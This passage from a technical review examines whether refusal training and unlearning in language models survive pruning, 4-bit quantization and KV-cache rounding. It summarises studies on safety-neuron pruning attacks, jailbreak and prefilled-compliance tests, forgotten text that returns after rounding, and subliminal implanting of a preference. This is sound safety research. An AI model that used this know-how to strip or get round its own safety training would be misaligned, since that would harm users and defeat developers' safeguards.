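Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mostly on the MLP weights. In this model, however, the MLP matrices hold about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices and restored about eight times as many refusals, so the effect per weight is similar. A second pair of models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, gives better evidence that refusal is concentrated in the MLP weights. There the MLP matrices hold about four times as many weights as the attention matrices, but they restored 42 of 90 refusals, compared with 5 for attention.

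The four-layer block that restored the most refusals, 13, is roughly a third of the way through the network and contains one seventh of the MLP weights. The other blocks restored between 4 and 11 each. Refusal was therefore somewhat concentrated in the RealSafe model, but no single block accounted for much of it.

The parts also depended on one another. Zong and colleagues had picked 100 prompts that the complete safety-trained model refused. The attention and MLP transplants restored at most 69 of those refusals between them, so at least 31 must have needed a combination of weights that neither transplant supplied. Adding more safety-trained weights did not always increase refusals. As Zong and colleagues added MLP blocks one by one, refusals rose to 64 with six blocks and fell to 61 with all seven.

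Training can change how heavily refusal relies on a small group of neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, gradually switched off the neurons that refusal relied on most, used DPO to teach the model to refuse without them, and then switched them back on. They tested four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters against two attacks that prune safety neurons, scoring the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1. For Llama 3 8B, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.11 under one attack and from 0.84 to 0.03 under the other. When they removed the refusal direction instead, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.05. For Llama 3.2 3B, the scores under the two pruning attacks fell less, from 0.74 to 0.33 and from 0.79 to 0.37.

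Some of this improvement may come simply from extra safety training. The success rate of ordinary jailbreak prompts against Llama 3 8B also fell, from 48% to 18%, although the training included none of those jailbreak techniques. But a model can become better at resisting jailbreaks and still depend on a small set of neurons. Circuit Breaker, an older defence, lowered the jailbreak rate slightly further, to 16%, and reduced the first pruning attack's score to 0.16, but the second attack still scored 0.79.

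### Whether any weights serve safety alone

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether any subspace of the weights (a set of directions and all their combinations) is specific to safety. For each of five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they took the strongest directions of the update that turned the base model into the aligned model. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either math problems or harmful replies, and kept only the part of the new update that lay in those directions.

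The directions amplified the effects of both mathematics and harmful training, whereas directions specific to safety should matter more for harmful training. Compared with random directions that kept an equal share of the update, they tended to produce better mathematics after mathematics training and more harmful replies after harmful training, though the differences were often small. In Llama 3.2 1B, unrestricted harmful training raised average harmfulness from 2.80 to 4.07 on a five-point scale. Restricting the update to the strongest three quarters of the directions gave 3.66, and random directions gave 3.56.

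Ponkshe and colleagues also trained models on mathematics data with 20% harmful examples mixed in, and then removed the part of the update that lay in the alignment directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability, so it did not filter out only the harmful part.

A third experiment compared the main directions of different weight updates without choosing a subspace in advance. All the updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the update from harmful training overlapped most with the one from mathematics training, not with the alignment update whose effect it reversed. The update from Ponkshe and colleagues' own safety tuning also overlapped more with mathematics training than with harmful training. The findings held when they used only DPO for the safety tuning. One weakness is that they tuned base models on safe replies, so their "safety" update probably includes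 changes from learning to answer questions at all.

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for a stable safety region among individual weights, neurons and layers. They ran four published methods for locating one, including Wei and colleagues', on ten different sets of harmful prompts. If a model has one safety region, all ten sets should identify it. They measured agreement by dividing the number of components in all ten regions by the number in at least one. In most settings, agreement was between 0.28 and 0.72. After they excluded components that ordinary tasks also needed, agreement was never above 0.37, and for Wei and colleagues' method on Llama-2-7B-chat it was between 0.17 and 0.35. They could not reproduce the published results for whole layers.

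This measure is strict, because a component that drops out of one region no longer counts as shared. Suppose that ten regions of equal size have 71% of their weights in common, and that the remaining 29% of each region is unique to it. The overlap is then only

0.71 / (0.71 + 10 × 0.29) ≈ 0.20

The low figures are strong evidence against a fixed region that any set of harmful prompts would reveal, but the regions that different sets reveal could still share a substantial core. The figures are also compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that safety neurons overlapped by more than 95% across five training runs with different random seeds, because Li and colleagues varied the prompts instead.

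The studies that find small critical regions and those that find no safety-specific region conflict less than their titles suggest. Removing weights tests whether refusal depends on them, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether anything else does. The same weights can be necessary for refusal and for much else. Wei and colleagues themselves found that removing the weights most important to refusal also destroyed ordinary ability. Chen and colleagues found about 15,000 neurons that mattered for both safety and helpfulness. When they replaced those neurons' activations in a safety-trained model with activations from a model trained to be helpful, the safety-trained model became more helpful and less safe.

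The studies still disagree somewhat about the small remainder that Wei and colleagues isolated from ordinary ability. Their 3% result concerns individual weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues tested directions. A scattered 3% of a matrix's entries can reach every row and column, so it need not match any small set of directions, and a test of the strongest directions could miss it. The 2.5% result is harder to reconcile because it also concerns directions. But Wei and colleagues derived their directions from how the finished model processes refusals, while Ponkshe and colleagues used weight updates, and the directions that carry a behaviour need not be the ones that training changed most.

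Refusal seems to rely heavily on a modest share of the network, most of which has other uses too. Researchers find different components depending on which prompts they use and how developers trained the model.

### Targeted removal compared with compression

The finding that losing 3% of the weights can destroy refusal doesn't mean that compression, which disturbs far more than 3%, must be dangerous, because Wei and colleagues removed the whole critical set at once. Removing a random 3% of the weights would delete only about 3% of that set. Their random-removal runs and Chen and colleagues' results for random neurons both show that the choice of components matters, not just their number.

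Quantization differs even more from targeted removal, because it shifts nearly every weight slightly instead of deleting a few selected ones. With round-to-nearest, critical weights would be at special risk only if they happened to be in groups with unusually coarse steps. Researchers can check for this by measuring the rounding error in safety-associated neurons.

Pruning seems more likely to damage refusal while sparing other abilities. Wei and colleagues excluded the weights most important for ordinary tasks when they isolated the ones critical to refusal. Pruning based on scores calculated from ordinary text might therefore rank some of these critical weights low and remove them sooner than random pruning would, though only tests on pruned models can show whether this happens.

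Refusal can fail even when the weights it depends on don't change, because changes to other weights can alter the activations that reach them. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 50 ordinary instruction examples, and the attack success rate rose to 91%. When they froze the roughly two thirds of the weights that mattered most for refusal, it still rose to 85%. Lost refusals after compression therefore would not prove that compression had damaged the critical weights. The targeted experiments show what would happen if compression destroyed a particular set of weights, but they are not evidence that it does.

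## What rounding does to a small weight change

The strongest evidence that rounding can undo training comes from unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular text, such as a copyrighted book, without retraining it from scratch. In several experiments, models recovered almost all of the forgotten text when their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding deletes some small weight changes but enlarges others, so the usual explanation, that the changes were too small to survive rounding, is incomplete.

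### Forgotten text that returns at 4 bits

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with two 7-billion-parameter models, one fine-tuned on BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter novels. They used several methods to make each model forget part of that text. Gradient ascent (GA) runs training in reverse to make the text less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts DPO to use only rejected replies. Either method can ruin a model when used alone, so developers add a second loss to preserve the model's performance on other text. This is either the ordinary training loss on text the model should keep (GDR) or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that text (KLR).

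To test verbatim memory, the researchers gave each model the opening of a forgotten passage and scored from 0 to 100 how closely its continuation matched the real one.

| Model | News, full precision | News, 8-bit | News, 4-bit | Books, full precision | Books, 8-bit | Books, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| GA + GDR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
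| GA + KLR | 14.1 | 15.3 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO + GDR | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + KLR | 16.6 | 17.0 | 34.1 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

On average, the models trained with a protective loss retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% at 4 bits. The 83% figure depends on which version of the original model is used as the baseline. For GA with KLR on the books, Zhang and colleagues report that 89% of the knowledge came back, which is 75.6 divided by the 4-bit original's 85.3. Dividing by the full-precision original's score instead gives 76%. Averaged over all four methods, both collections and a question-answering test, recovery against the full-precision originals is about 62%.

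The news results strongly suggest that rounding erased the weight change made by unlearning. Three of the four unlearned models scored within a point of the quantized original. Quantization also restored knowledge that unlearning had damaged by accident. GA with KLR had lowered the score to 23.1 on news the model was supposed to remember, but at 4 bits it rose to 45.8, close to the quantized original's 48.2. Random damage would be unlikely to repair a model in this way. GPTQ and AWQ gave nearly the same results as round-to-nearest.

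### The bucket argument

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little unlearning changes the weights. The benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, at least ten times lower than in ordinary training, and the protective loss limits the changes further. Rounding gives the same value to every weight within an interval one step wide, called a bucket. If nearly every weight stays in its bucket during unlearning, quantizing the unlearned model nearly reproduces the quantized original. By their formula, 8-bit buckets are one-sixteenth as wide as 4-bit ones, which would explain why forgetting survived at 8 bits.

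*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured the overlap using GA with GDR on the news articles. Unlearning changed the weights by 0.00003 on average and left 83% of them unchanged. With one 4-bit grid per matrix, 99.94% of the weights stayed in the same bucket. With a single grid for the whole model, the share rounded to 100.00%.

The single grid had a step of 0.268 because it covered the full range from the smallest weight in the model to the largest. Typical weights in models of this size are a few hundredths, so almost all of them would round to one or two values and the model would stop working. Group-wise formats have finer steps. For normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, in groups of 64, the usual 4-bit step is about 0.006, or 45 times finer.

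Two models with a high overlap can also behave differently. In Mishra and Mehreen's results, the 4-bit unlearned model scored 24.4 on verbatim memory and the 4-bit original scored 36.2, although they conclude that the two are functionally indistinguishable.

### Why a small change survives on average

A weight change smaller than a bucket can survive rounding, though some versions of the bucket argument treat all such changes as lost. Mishra and Mehreen state that any change smaller than the step disappears. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) includes a theorem that makes a similar mistake, claiming that changes under half a step always vanish. They are guaranteed to vanish only if the weight starts at the exact centre of its bucket. If grid points are 0.10 apart, a weight of 0.149 rounds to 0.10 and a weight of 0.151 rounds to 0.20, so a change of 0.002 in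 the weight moves the stored value by 0.10, fifty times as far.

Suppose a weight is equally likely to be anywhere within a step of width s, and training shifts it by d, which is smaller than s. The weight crosses a boundary with probability |d|/s, and if it does, its rounded value moves by a full step in the direction of d. Therefore

expected change = (|d| / s) × s = |d|, in the direction of d

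variance = (|d| / s) × s² − d² ≈ s|d|

With a step of 0.006 and a shift of 0.00003, the probability that a weight's rounded value changes is 0.5%. If 200 such weights each rise by 0.00003, the total increase is 0.006. On average, rounding raises one of them by 0.006 and leaves the other 199 at their previous rounded values, so the total increase is the same. Audio engineers use this principle, called dithering, to preserve sounds that are quieter than the smallest step a digital recording can store.

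Rounding adds noise to the update. The standard deviation of the change in one weight is √(0.006 × 0.00003), or about 0.00042. That is 14 times the shift of 0.00003, so over a whole matrix the norm of the noise is about 14 times the norm of the update.

The ratio of rounding noise to weight change is lower when training changes some weights much more than others, because the same average change then has a larger norm. In Mishra and Mehreen's model, only 17% of the weights changed. With a rounding step of 0.006, the norm of the noise would be at most about six times the norm of that change.

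These illustrative calculations assume that the weights' positions within their steps are uniform, independent of one another and unrelated to the update. This is reasonable for most weights, since a group spans many steps. It fails for the largest and smallest weights in each group, because they set the grid, and changing them moves it. The formula is only approximate for NF4, which has uneven steps, and for GPTQ, which by design makes its errors depend on one another.

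The same reasoning explains Shiromani's mild rounding test on OLMo 2, in which bf16 storage deleted nearly half of a DPO update's changes but barely altered its leverage. It also shows why counting the weights that stay in the same bucket is misleading. An 8-bit format with groups of 64 would have a step of about 0.00035, so a shift of 0.00003 would leave more than 90% of the weights in the same bucket, yet forgetting survives at 8 bits.

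### Whether the noise hides the update

Noise with 14 times the norm of the update might seem certain to drown it, but the noise is spread over every direction in the matrix, and the update may not be. In a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096, an update that changes each entry by 0.00003 has a norm of 0.12. If its rank is 1, all of that norm is in one direction, and its largest singular value is also 0.12. For a random matrix with independent entries of standard deviation σ, the largest singular value is approximately

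σ × 2√4,096 = 128σ

| Matrix | Typical entry | Norm | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 update | 0.00003 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Random full-rank update | 0.00003 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| Noise added to the update | 0.00042 | 1.7 | 0.05 |
| Whole 4-bit rounding error | 0.0017 | 7.1 | 0.22 |

The rank-1 update is more than twice as strong as the noise's strongest direction. The noise obscures the full-rank update because the noise's strongest direction is 14 times as strong as the update's.

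The last row shows the total error from rounding the model's weights, which is present even without an update. Its typical entry is s/√12, the standard deviation of a value spread evenly over one step. Along its strongest direction the error reaches 0.22, more than even the rank-1 update, but that direction is unlikely to be the one the update uses. For an input of length one along the rank-1 update's input direction, the update moves the output by 0.12 along a single line. The rounding error moves the output by about 0.11, but this movement is spread over 4,096 dimensions, so only about 0.0017 falls on the update's line. A full-rank update would move the output by only 0.0019, about the same as the rounding error along that line.

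Real updates are between these extremes. The full fine-tuning for refusal described earlier had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. An update with that stable rank and a norm of 0.12 would have a largest singular value of 0.012 to 0.019. That is smaller than the largest singular value of the noise, but still about 7 to 11 times the rounding error along the update's own direction.

So rounding would leave a concentrated refusal update largely intact but add error of similar size in other directions. This happens in every layer, and later layers can amplify or cancel the error, so examining one matrix isn't enough to tell whether the model still refuses.

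### An update measured at 4 bits

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, provide a direct check. They used rank-8 LoRA to give Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a preference for pandas, added the update to the weights, and quantized both the trained model and the base model. If d is the update and d_Q is the difference between the two quantized models, the share of the update that survives along its own direction is

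survival = ⟨d_Q, d⟩ / ⟨d, d⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying two sets of weights entry by entry and adding the results. Complete erasure would give 0, and the derivation above predicts 1. Survival was 99.4% under NF4 and 99.8% under half-quadratic quantization (HQQ), a method that needs no calibration data. Two training runs with different random seeds gave the same figures.

The update was small enough for the bucket argument to apply. Its norm was about 5.7 over roughly 6.5 billion weights, or about 0.00007 per weight. The unlearning update in *QUAIL* was concentrated in so few weights that its typical size was at least as large. If rounding always erased changes this small, survival would have been close to zero.

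The experiment also allows a check on the noise. Masud and Shefa compared the rounding errors of the trained model with those of the base model and found cosine similarities of 0.96 for NF4 and 0.88 for HQQ. The noise added to the update is the difference between those two sets of errors. For errors of equal size, the derivation gives

cosine ≈ 1 − 6 × (average |d|) / s

If the changes are roughly normally distributed and the step is again 0.006, the predicted cosine is 0.94, between the two measurements. The measured values imply noise of about 7 times the update's norm for NF4 and 12 times for HQQ, compared with a predicted 8. HQQ may be noisier because it adjusts the grid to fit each group, so a small update can shift the grid. The missing 0.2% to 0.6% of the update is more than chance should produce, so rounding also causes a slight systematic loss.

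This result comes from one model with one harmless preference, and the update was low-rank by design. The derivation of the survival figure doesn't require low rank, but the figure would be worth measuring on an update from full safety training. The preference strengthened under HQQ and weakened sharply under NF4, so survival in the weights didn't guarantee stable behaviour.

### Rounding error and safety updates compared

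For normally distributed weights in groups of 64, the rounding error is about 9% of the norm of the weights at 4 bits and about 0.5% at 8 bits. The released OLMo 2 DPO update that Shiromani measured was 0.085% of the norm, so the 4-bit error is about 100 times as large as the update and the 8-bit error is about six times as large.

The error from 8-bit rounding is much larger than a DPO update, but it may change the model's predictions less because DPO updates have high leverage. If rounding error acts like a random change, and a DPO update of this size has leverage in the range Shiromani found (378 to 22,570), then 4-bit rounding would change predictions between half as much and 30 times as much as the DPO stage did. 8-bit rounding would change them at most a tenth as much. These estimates are rough because the quadratic approximation behind leverage may fail for an error of 9%.

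The estimate gives a reason why 8-bit copies would behave like the original and 4-bit copies would differ, even if rounding erased none of the update. The disturbance account therefore also predicts the contrast that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the width of the buckets.

SFT can also change the weights a lot. The SFT stage in which Olmo 3 learned to refuse moved the weights by about 16% of their norm, which is more than the 4-bit rounding error. With the step size used here, roughly 40% of the weights would round to a different 4-bit value after that stage, and far fewer would after a short round of SFT.

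### Later tests of unlearning

If the update survives in the weights, the return of forgotten text needs another explanation. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, propose that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region of weight space where the text stays suppressed, and that rounding pushes it out. For a small perturbation ε, the loss changes by approximately

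change in loss ≈ g·ε + ½ εᵀHε

Here g is the slope of the loss and H is its curvature. When the researchers moved an unlearned model's weights in two random directions, the loss changed much more steeply on the forgotten text than on other text.

They then simulated rounding in the most sensitive weights during unlearning. For GA with KLR on the books, this lowered verbatim memory at 4 bits from 75.6 to 6.2, while knowledge of the text to be kept was 32.2, close to the ordinary unlearned model's 33.7 before rounding. This fits the idea of a narrow region, but training with simulated rounding may also have made the weight changes larger, which would explain the result under the bucket argument too. Wang and colleagues also report that verbatim memory of the news articles rises at 4 bits from 13% to 54% of the original model's. Their baseline scores match those of Zhang and colleagues to the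 decimal, so this is not a separate replication.

A cleaner test would quantize the original model and then add the unrounded unlearning update. If the model no longer reproduced the text, rounding the update would explain why quantization had restored it. If the model still reproduced the text, the update must depend on surrounding weights that rounding had changed.

Other experiments do replicate the recovery, though not for every method. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that verbatim memory of the books rose from 0 to 49.2 at 4 bits for NPO with KLR, and from 0 to 71.3 for SimNPO, a variant of NPO. It did not rise for RMU, a method that disrupts the model's activations on the text to forget. Zhang and colleagues had found a rise from 14.2 to 50.5 for RMU, but before rounding, their model was so badly damaged that it scored 0 on the knowledge it was supposed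 to keep. Rounding raised that score to 41.8.

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, accept the bucket argument and propose using LoRA to make the changes larger. But their results for ordinary full fine-tuning show almost no recovery. Across six methods and both collections of text, no memorisation score rose by more than 1.4 points at 4 bits. Some of the news models had forgotten little, so they had little to recover. On the books, however, GA with either protective loss cut verbatim memory from 99.7 to 0, and it stayed at 0 after rounding. Models trained with the same combinations did recover text in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so the outcome must depend on details of the model or the training as well as the method.

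Ranjan and colleagues offer evidence that larger, more concentrated weight changes help unlearning survive rounding. In a one-billion-parameter model, they report that 0.7% to 0.9% of the weights moved by at least half a 4-bit step in ordinary unlearning, compared with 5.6% when they changed only selected layers. But in the same table, the median change in those layers is 1.18 times half a step, which would mean that more than half of the weights passed the threshold. The two figures cannot both be right as defined, so the comparison is weak evidence.

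Unlearning methods that work through the model's activations have generally survived rounding better. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) reports that 4-bit rounding slightly weakened forgetting in Llama2-7B, had no effect in Gemma-7B and increased forgetting in Qwen2-7B. *KUDA* (2026) found that forgotten knowledge, including hazardous knowledge, did not consistently return at 8 or 4 bits.

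### Why unlearning may be more fragile than refusal

Unlearning and refusal training both tend to leave the underlying ability in place, so a disturbance can expose it. But unlearning requires the model to make finer distinctions. The model must suppress particular passages while still answering questions about closely related text, such as a fan encyclopedia of the same novels, and this probably takes many small, carefully balanced changes. Refusal applies to a broad category of harmful requests, and a few directions in the activations strongly influence it. If the safety update is also concentrated in a few directions, it should stand out from the rounding noise better than an unlearning update of the same size.

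The training objectives differ too. Gradient ascent raises the loss on a text with no natural stopping point, while the protective loss counteracts this. SFT on refusals lowers the loss towards a minimum, where small weight changes should matter less. No one has directly tested whether either difference matters, and DPO on refusals may be closer to unlearning, since the unlearning method NPO is adapted from DPO.

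A result from Zhang and colleagues is evidence against assuming that refusal survives rounding. They trained a model to reply that it did not know the answer when asked about certain famous people. Training lowered its score on questions about them from 76.4 to 25.7, but rounding to 4 bits raised it to 47.3. Under adversarial questions, the score fell from 77.7 to 34.2 with training and rose to 66.9 with rounding. The trained model still scored 76.6 on fill-in-the-blank tests, compared with 85.9 before training, so it had kept most of the knowledge and mainly learned to decline. Rounding removed much of that refusal. The refusal was narrow, because it applied to some famous people and not others, and we can't tell from the scores whether rounding erased the update or disturbed its effect.

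## Controlled tests of why refusal changes under quantization

The scores could not show whether rounding had erased the refusals about famous people or only disturbed them. One way to find out is to change the weights by as much as quantization does, but in a different pattern, and see whether the model's behaviour changes in the same way. Kaya ran this test on refusal, and Masud and Shefa ran it on a harmless preference. In both experiments, errors of equal size could shift a model's behaviour in opposite directions.

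### Two shifts with opposite signs

Kaya compared 4-bit builds of three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with their 16-bit originals. The main builds used round-to-nearest quantization in groups of 64. Both versions of each model answered the same prompts. Kaya recorded the main tests in a private repository, not a public registry, before collecting their data.

The comparison needed a baseline because even a trivial change to the weights alters many replies. An 8-bit build predicted ordinary text as well as the original did, but only 7% to 35% of its replies matched the original's token for token, depending on the model. The judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate moved by at most 1.2 points. At 4 bits, the labels changed about twice as often. Kaya therefore counted only the net shift in a rate as an effect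 of quantization, not the number of prompts whose label changed.

Zhuang, Li and Fan, in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a formula for how small a net shift such a test can find. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable shift is at most

2.8 × √(d / m)

where d is the share of prompts whose label differs between the two builds and m is the number of prompts. With 562 prompts and labels changing on 18% of them, as in Kaya's first test of Qwen2.5-3B, this gives 5.0 points. With 100 prompts it would be about 12.

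In that first test, each reply to a harmful request began with eight prefilled tokens of compliance, which the model had to continue. Aligned models refuse mainly through their first few tokens, so a weakened refusal should be easiest to see in this test. The second test used 400 jailbreak prompts, and the model wrote the whole reply itself.

| Change at 4 bits, in points | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
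|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content after a forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Compliance with jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 18.0% of replies at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits, according to the judge. The rise was 11.0 points according to a second judge, Llama Guard, and 19.4 points based on Kaya's own labels. The direction is well supported, but the 19.4-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 6.0 to 33.4 points. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of replies in which the judge had given the two replies different labels. Only the 4-bit reply was harmful in 34 of these pairs and only the 16-bit reply in 9, a net difference of 25 prompts out of 562, or 4.4 points. The other 15 points come from a sample of 50 of the 461 pairs in which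 the judge had given both replies the same label, and a single sampled pair could count for as much as 2.8 points.

Kaya also labeled more replies harmful than the judge did, for both versions of the model. Most replies reached the 128-token limit. Kaya counted a reply as harmful if it had clearly begun to comply by then, whereas the judge tended to label a reply harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself.

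The shift in Qwen2.5-3B depended on the format. It was +4.1 points with groups of 32 and +8.0 with a mixture of 4-bit and 6-bit matrices. With MXFP4 it was −0.7, but MXFP4 damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary replies more than any of those formats did, so general damage doesn't explain the lost refusals.

Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. Its 8-bit build showed no significant change, and its MXFP4 build complied 16.0 percentage points less often. The 4-bit build was no better at recognising harm. It refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 9.5% at 16 bits, while its refusals of plain harmless requests hardly changed. This suggests that the 4-bit build had become more likely to refuse jailbreak-style writing, although Kaya had not planned the comparison and did not correct it for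 multiple testing.

When Kaya started Llama-3.2-3B's replies to the same jailbreak prompts with a generic compliant phrase, the difference between the quantized and original versions disappeared (−1.3 points). So on these prompts, quantization changed how the model began its reply but had little effect on the rest, which fits the evidence that refusal is shallow.

The Qwen3-4B results show the risk of relying on small samples. In a preliminary run on 200 jailbreak prompts, the model's 4-bit build complied 10.0 percentage points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction.

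### Errors of the same size in other patterns

The 4-bit build is W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding error. Kaya made several artificial versions of each shifted model by changing one property of E at a time. Subtracting E reverses the sign of every error but keeps its size. Shuffling E within each group of 64 weights keeps the same set of values but breaks the link between each weight and its own error. Replacing E with Gaussian noise keeps only the norm of each row. Halving or doubling E changes its size but keeps its pattern.

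| Weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Error subtracted | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffles | −1.8, +0.9, +2.7 | −7.3, −6.0, −1.0 |
| Three Gaussian draws | −2.5, +1.1, +2.0 | +0.3, +0.8, +6.5 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The size of the disturbance alone does not appear to explain the real build's effect, because the reversed, shuffled and Gaussian versions were disturbances of the same size but did not all shift the models as the real build did. The six random versions produced average shifts of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, neither significantly different from zero. Reversing the error reversed the estimated shift in both models. Neither reversed shift was significant alone, but both differed clearly from the real build's.

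Across the scaled versions, behaviour changed almost in proportion to the error, by +4.6 points per unit in Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 in Llama-3.2-3B. This is what a first-order approximation predicts. If a is the scale of the error and g lists how strongly the compliance rate responds to a small change in each weight, then

shift ≈ a × ⟨g, E⟩

where the brackets again mean the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Reversing E reverses the sum, and doubling E doubles it. A random error is as likely to agree with g as to oppose it, so its effect is zero on average, though a single draw can still push the model either way.

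Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error. Even so, the real errors may simply be large draws from much the same distribution as the random ones. Single random draws shifted refusal in Llama-3.2-3B by as much as 7.3 points one way and 6.5 the other. The six draws had a standard deviation of about 5 points, some of which comes from testing a limited number of prompts, and the real build was only about 1.8 standard deviations from their mean. For Qwen2.5-3B, the real build was about 2.8 standard deviations away. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only on the two shifts already known to be large, and a result chosen for its size will tend to stand out from unselected random draws.

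Llama-3.2-3B may also lean slightly towards refusal whenever its weights change. Half the sum of the real and reversed shifts isolates the part that does not change sign with the error:

(−10.3 + 3.7) / 2 = −3.3

That is up to a third of the real shift, with an interval from −6.6 to zero. Results from other builds offer mixed support. MXFP4's error is nearly unrelated to the default build's, with a cosine similarity of only 0.07, yet both made the model less compliant. GPTQ also lowered compliance, by 5.2 points. AWQ and Q4_K_M had no significant effect, and both estimates were slightly positive.

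Those two methods also differed on Qwen2.5-3B. AWQ reproduced most of the model's shift (+4.8 points), but Q4_K_M did not (−1.2). Q4_K_M's extra bits can't explain this, because the build with groups of 32 also used 5.00 bits per weight and did shift the model.

A standard quality check could easily miss changes like these. At half the real quantization error, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.005 nats per token on its own earlier replies, a perplexity increase of about 0.5%, yet its compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points.

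Kaya also measured how the real error shifted activations along the refusal direction at the start of a reply. It moved Qwen2.5-3B's activations away from refusal and Llama-3.2-3B's slightly towards it, which matched their behaviour. But these shifts did not reliably predict behaviour. Qwen2.5-3B's activations moved even further from refusal on the jailbreak prompts, where its compliance did not rise. Doubling Llama-3.2-3B's error gave the largest increase in refusal but moved the activations away from refusal. Kaya cites a 2025 paper by Chhabra and Khalili that found the refusal direction itself almost unchanged by 8-bit and AWQ quantization, so a model can keep its refusal direction and still refuse different requests.

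All these results come from models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that always chose the most likely next token. Deployed models usually sample instead, and sampling alone changed the label on 15% to 19% of forced-start prompts between two runs of the same 16-bit weights. The main judge was a 4-bit model, and Kaya was the only human labeller.

### An implanted preference that moves both ways

Masud and Shefa studied a preference for pandas, which is easier to measure than refusal. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences written by a model instructed to prefer pandas. The sequences never mentioned pandas, but the copies picked up the preference, an effect called subliminal learning. When asked for their favourite animal in 50 ways, the copies gave "panda" a probability of 53% to 56%, compared with 17% for control models trained on sequences from a neutral model.

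To measure the effect of quantization, the researchers quantized the controls too and compared the gap before and after:

strength = (trained − control at 4 bits) / (trained − control at 16 bits)

A value of 1 means the preference is as strong as before. HQQ raised the trained models' panda probability to 61–67%, a strength of about 1.3, while NF4 lowered it to 28–30%, a strength of about 0.3. The two methods' rounding errors differed in size by only 4%, and both preserved more than 99% of the update along its own direction.

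Shuffling HQQ's errors within groups of 64 weights gave strengths from 0.22 to 1.58, a range that includes the results of both quantizers. This agrees with Kaya's finding that the arrangement of the errors determines the direction of the change. Reversing the errors had a weaker effect than it did on refusal. When HQQ was applied to every layer, including the output layer, the strength was 1.33 to 1.40. Reversing its errors gave 0.90, only slightly below the original. Gaussian noise of the same size lowered the panda probability in all three draws, by 1 to 22 points. This preference may therefore tend to weaken under disturbance in general, as well as being sensitive to the particular error.

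Masud and Shefa then taught the preference explicitly, with ordinary text that mentioned pandas, and stopped when it was about as strong as the subliminal one. This preference hardly depended on the choice of quantizer. With the output layer left in 16 bits, its strength stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 under both 4-bit methods. Reversing and shuffling the errors produced a wider range, 0.64 to 1.02, so explicit training protected the preference considerably but not completely.

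Subliminal training also took more steps than explicit training (342 versus 9) and changed the weights more. Masud and Shefa therefore cannot tell whether the subliminal preference was fragile because of how the models learned it or because its update was larger. Neither explanation fits well with the erasure hypothesis, which predicts that the smaller update would be easier to lose.

Ordinary safety training is more like the explicit case, because it pairs harmful requests directly with refusals. The fourfold gap between HQQ and NF4 may therefore exaggerate how much refusal would vary between quantizers. The experiment tests one harmless preference in one model and measures only the first token of the answer.

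### Lost refusals with the weights untouched

Some serving systems quantize temporary results as well as, or instead of, the weights. For every token it reads or writes, a model computes two lists of numbers in each layer, called a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to determine how much each earlier token matters, then combines the earlier values accordingly. The system stores the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. In long conversations this cache can take up most of the memory, so operators round its contents to fewer bits.

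Rounding the cache leaves the safety-trained weights unchanged, so the erasure hypothesis cannot explain any refusals lost this way. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven chat models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, keeping the weights at 16 bits. Of the requests a model refused with a 16-bit cache, they report the share it answered once the cache was rounded.

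| Bits in the cache | Refusals that turned into compliance |
|---|---|
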